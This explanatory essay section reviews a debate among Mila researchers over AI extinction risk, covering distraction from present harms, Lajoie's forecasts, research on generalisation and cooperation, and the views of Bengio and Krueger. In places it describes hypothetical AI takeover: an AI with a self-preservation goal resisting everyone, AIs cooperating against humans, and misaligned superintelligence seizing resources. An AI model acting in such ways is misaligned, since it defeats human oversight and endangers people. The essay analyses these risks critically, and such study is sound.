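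Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the fear that extinction warnings distract from present harms is largely unsupported, though they concede that some distraction is possible. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

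They rely heavily on a review of what happened in the months after the extinction statement. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose. The estimated effects of interest in extinction on interest in other AI topics were mostly hard to distinguish from zero, with a moderate drop for copyright and a moderate rise for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. The clearest sign of crowding out came from Britain's AI Safety Summit that month, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said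 other forums were better suited to present harms.

Attention to present harms didn't collapse in 2023, but it might have grown faster without the warnings, since ChatGPT was drawing interest to almost everything about AI. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so some of that year's awards may have been decided before the extinction statement.

Some legislators have made the essay's argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. This suggests that lawmakers can stay focused on those issues despite extinction warnings, although the need to say so also suggests that the warnings do draw some people's attention.

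The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide a rough check on whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms, because they came soon after a surge in such warnings. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses, utility bills that people linked to data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The journalist Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI hadn't decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both the poll and Hashim may be right, since voters can call an issue a major factor without changing their vote over it.

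Voters and candidates evidently hadn't forgotten about present harms. But an election has no control group, and people notice rising electricity bills whatever anyone says about extinction. The new Congress may offer a better test. WilmerHale expects hearings and document requests on chip exports, military uses of AI, cybersecurity and how companies test their models, and thinks lawmakers may also ask about bias. Researchers could count how much time Congress spends on workers, children and biased decisions, and whether it spends less when extinction is on the agenda. This would be a much closer test of Richards's "slot" than asking the public to rate headlines.

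## What Lajoie has said himself, and the disagreement at Mila

The essay gives the joint position of four people. In September 2023, two months after it appeared, Lajoie, Richards and Sridhar discussed it with an interviewer who wanted the AI safety community to understand its critics better. Agüera y Arcas didn't take part. The write-up, published that October, is the fullest known record of Lajoie's own views on extinction, although it quotes him directly only once and paraphrases the rest.

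### The September 2023 interview

Lajoie complained that when he explains why extinction doesn't greatly worry him, people who take it very seriously typically bring up other risks that are very bad but wouldn't kill everyone, and imply that he is denying those too. He said he wasn't, because AI could lead to "all sorts of gravely negative harms". Sridhar had noticed a similar switch, from an AI that has its own goals to a human organisation that uses a powerful AI. The three therefore preferred the term "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk".

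Lajoie also defined the alignment community more broadly than most people in the debate. He included everyone who tries to make AI do what humans want, such as AI ethics researchers and engineers at large companies, and counted people focused on existential risk as one subgroup. Sridhar feared that the open letters would pull people and money from the wider community into that subgroup, whose work she found too mathematical and too focused on rogue AI rather than misuse. This surprised the interviewer, because organisations that worry about extinction often call for better governance too.

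When the interviewer asked how soon AI might transform society, Sridhar doubted that combining researchers' guesses gives reliable data. Richards compared such surveys to polling palaeontologists on the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur. The evidence is so thin that the right answer is "we don't know", and averaging the guesses and adding a confidence interval would only make that ignorance look scientific.

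The interviewer then compared AI to climate change, asking whether we should deal with the harm climate change is already doing and forget about cutting emissions. The three replied that scientists understand emissions far better than they understand future AI. Sridhar added that everyone knows the remedy for climate change, while experts disagree about whether pausing AI would make anyone safer. Richards put AI roughly where climate science was in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble the evidence for climate change around 2000.

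This comparison is a little awkward for Richards, because the scientists who worried about the climate in the 1970s were right. He accepted that earlier limits on emissions would have made today's transition easier, but thought that limiting industry too soon would have deprived people of many of its benefits. He could also have pointed out that other experts of that era predicted mass famines that never came, and nobody could be sure at the time which warnings to believe.

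All three suggested that the two communities petition politicians together for policies both already support: audits of AI systems, systems whose workings people can interpret, and a ban on developing lethal autonomous weapons. Richards said he would have supported the extinction statement if it had said only that researchers need to consider extinction. The interview doesn't record whether Lajoie would have signed that version.

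### Lajoie's forecast and the AI of 2026

Lajoie made one forecast, without giving a date. As the interviewer summarised it, he believed that models would generally improve but would keep failing on very specific tasks, which would leave them short of human robustness and generality "for some time".

He was right about the improvement, which has gone further than most researchers expected in 2023. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in a plane that had been open since 1946. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the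 Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Models have also improved at more ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

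That still leaves more than half of the projects below a professional's standard. The research group Epoch AI found a similar shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), published the same month. It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

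Lajoie's forecast has therefore held up so far, but the failures don't look quite as he described them, because picking out what matters in a set of results is a general skill rather than a very specific task. He also gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong until models match people at everything. The jump on the Remote Labor Index took thirteen months, so "some time" may be short.

The forecast also matters less to the question of extinction than it might seem. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that an AI wouldn't need every human ability to be dangerous. If it matched the best human AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and their work could soon fill the remaining gaps in its abilities, including robotics. A model that proves famous theorems but writes a poor report fits Lajoie's forecast,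 but it could also be a step towards what Bengio fears. Lajoie could fairly reply that the weaknesses Epoch found are the ones that would hold back an automated researcher.

### His research on generalisation and cooperation

Two of Lajoie's later papers bear on the argument. Neither is a statement about extinction, and any link to the essay is an inference.

The first paper deals with a possible cause of the uneven performance he predicted. People can usually combine skills they learned separately. Someone who can summarise a text and write French can write a summary in French without having practised that combination. This ability matters because even a few skills can be combined into more tasks than any training set can cover.

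Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, tested whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can do the same. They built artificial tasks from a small set of components so they could control exactly which combinations a model saw in training. The models had to work out each task from examples in their input. They struggled with new combinations, even though a transformer can in principle represent the solution. They succeeded only when the researchers added a bottleneck that forced the network to identify the task separately from carrying it out.

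This gives some support to the idea that a model can be very good at what it has practised and still fail on a closely related task. But the result depends on the set-up. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), researchers trained transformers on very few combinations of functions and found that they could handle exponentially many new ones, especially when the model could work through intermediate steps. Leading models now do much of their reasoning in such steps. The bottleneck also shows that a change of design can remove this kind of failure, so the failure is weak grounds for expecting the problem to last. Lajoie wrote in 2025 that compositionality, the property both papers study, is a "fuzzy concept" and difficult to quantify.

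The second paper continues the work on cooperation that he, Richards and Agüera y Arcas published in 2024. The agents in that work took account of how their partners learn, but such methods often assume that the partner isn't doing the same. If it is, each agent has to predict a partner that is predicting it, and so on without end.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having each agent treat itself as part of the world it predicts, so that it predicts its own next action along with what it will observe. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about the universe, including its own behaviour and everyone else's, and updates their probabilities as it sees more. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth. The agents initially give higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions.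 A universe full of similar agents is shorter to describe than one full of different agents, so they are inclined to reason that similar agents behave alike.

The effect is easiest to see when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Under classical game theory, an agent should betray, because betrayal scores higher whatever the other player does. But an exact copy will make the same choice, so both players get either 3 points or 1, and an agent that reasons this way cooperates. With these numbers, the partner doesn't have to be identical. If it makes the same choice with probability *s*, the agent averages 3*s* points by cooperating and 5(1 − *s*) + *s* by betraying, so cooperating is better whenever *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

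Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into a pattern in which each does nearly the best it can, given its own beliefs about the others. This makes new forms of cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee them. The agents are also idealisations that no computer could run exactly.

The paper doesn't clearly support the essay's prediction that AI and humanity will come to depend on each other, because its reasoning works best between agents that resemble each other. One of its examples is several AIs built from the same base model. A superintelligence might have far more reason to expect a copy of itself to mirror its choices than to expect people to. The same reasoning could then help AIs cooperate with each other against us. The game also assumes that each player's choice matters to the other, and Bengio argues that mutually beneficial deals hold only while neither side can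 be confident of defeating the other.

Richards introduced the paper on Bluesky by asking how we can ensure that AI learns to cooperate rather than compete. This suggests that he doesn't think AI will cooperate automatically, though he was writing about how to train AI, not about extinction.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

In 2012, Bengio said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but that people should ask him again in ten years, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

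In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio writes that he had long thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of AI, and understood the argument but did not change his own work. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was mainly struck by how well it worked. Then GPT-4, probably without any fundamental change in design, got better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years.

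Bengio also came to think that AI wouldn't stop at the human level. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio and Lajoie were looking at the same flawed models in 2023. Lajoie expected the flaws to persist, while Bengio paid more attention to how fast they were disappearing. Developments in the three years since support Bengio's view of the pace of progress, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

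Bengio's way of estimating the danger is close to what Richards objected to. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), asks readers to assign probabilities to four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
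- C: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The overall risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a risk of about 19%. Someone who answers 10% to the first three and 90% to the last gets about 0.2%, roughly a hundred times lower. Two people can use the formula to see where they disagree, but not to find out who is right. Bengio gave his 5-to-20-year range 95% confidence in this post and 90% in the other one that summer, which rather supports Richards's suspicion that such figures aren't measurements.

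Lajoie's complaint applies here too. Statement B is about misuse, and a catastrophe in Bengio's sense may fall well short of extinction, so the total can't refute someone who doubts only that a rogue AI will kill everyone. But misuse and rogue AI are hard to separate completely. One of Bengio's examples under C is an AI that a person has given a strong goal of self-preservation. The person starts that disaster, but the AI could then resist everyone, including that person.

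Bengio accepts that no mathematical model can settle the debate. He recalls that in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi, who put the chance at 10%, thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Richards's palaeontologist can admit that she doesn't know the dinosaur's colour because nothing depends on it, but governments have to decide about AI before they know, and Bengio points out that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. Sridhar's objection is still reasonable, because a precaution is only worth taking if there is good reason to think it will help.

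### Bengio's answer to his colleagues

In *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, a 2023 interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the science writer Susan D'Agostino asked Bengio how people at Mila had reacted to his change of mind. He said the most frequent reaction came from people who were mostly worried about current harms such as discrimination. They feared that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would draw attention from injustices already happening. The essay makes the same claim about distraction, although Bengio didn't attribute it to Lajoie or the other authors.

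Bengio had replied to this worry in the *FAQ*, a few weeks before the essay appeared. He wrote that the droughts climate change is already causing are no reason to ignore future sea-level rise, and that media attention to extinction was speeding up political discussion of AI regulation in general. By 2024, people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks. He answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of child labourers, and that infighting among people who want to protect the public makes it harder to get AI regulated at all.

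The climate analogy won't persuade anyone who shares the essay's doubts, because sea-level rise is well established, unlike the prospect of a rogue superintelligence. Bengio's argument is stronger when he points out that both problems need many of the same measures, such as audits, oversight and tests for potential harm. Lajoie, Richards and Sridhar had put audits on their own list. Bengio also describes bias and discrimination as part of the wider problem of alignment, which is very close to how Lajoie describes the field.

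Their clearest conflict over policy is about open release. Bengio would not make public the code and parameters of general systems that people could turn into weapons, and would ideally leave such systems to neutral international organisations. According to the essay, limits of this kind could reduce transparency and help monopolies. Bengio takes that concern seriously. In 2024 he called the question of whether knowledge should always be free painful, and thought that releasing the systems of that time might still do more good than harm.

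### Krueger's testimony

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Université de Montréal and Mila, is more alarmed than Bengio. He told Canada's parliament that he was already worried about extinction when he came to Montreal to study under Bengio. He had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. He also said he initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

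Krueger argued that nobody understands how existing AI systems work, because developers train them instead of designing them piece by piece. He said developers know how to instil goals only approximately, and even a small error might lead a superintelligence to take resources that people need to survive. He also argued that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He thought superintelligence was about five years away if nobody intervened, and that no amount of investment would solve the problem of control in the foreseeable future. He wanted an international effort to slow or pause development. If necessary, he would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he thought feasible because so few companies are involved.

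The essay argues that researchers who really believed the danger was close would want to outlaw the chips, and that most researchers don't. Krueger does want to outlaw them, so his position is consistent, but acting on it would be enormously costly if he were wrong about the timing. Some of his claims are also very strong, such as the claim that no amount of research will solve the problem, which is hard to know in advance.

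Like Krueger, Bengio fears extinction, but he evidently doesn't share Krueger's pessimism about whether researchers can find a way to prevent it without stopping AI development. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $30 million to build a safe "non-agentic" AI, one that doesn't pursue goals of its own, according to Fortune (2025). The AI would help keep other companies' systems safe. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution and had raised his optimism "by a big margin".

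### Lajoie since 2023

Lajoie has kept working with people on the other side of the argument. In February 2025 he and Bengio co-authored a paper on statistical inference with others. At the end of his 2023 account of changing his mind, Bengio thanks Eric Elmoznino, a member of Lajoie's lab, among others. These links don't show what anyone thinks about extinction, but they don't suggest that the disagreement has divided Mila either.

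That same month, Mila announced that Lajoie had joined a programme in which officials can consult researchers about AI policy. His Bluesky feed from February to December 2025 is mostly about neuroscience and machine learning, and Lajoie (2025) wrote nothing of his own there about extinction. No later statement by him on the subject has come to light. The closest he came was to repost a recommendation of a *Guardian* article about the International AI Safety Report, an evidence assessment that Bengio chairs. According to the article's summary, opinion on the risk of human extinction varies, and the repost doesn't show which opinion Lajoie now holds.
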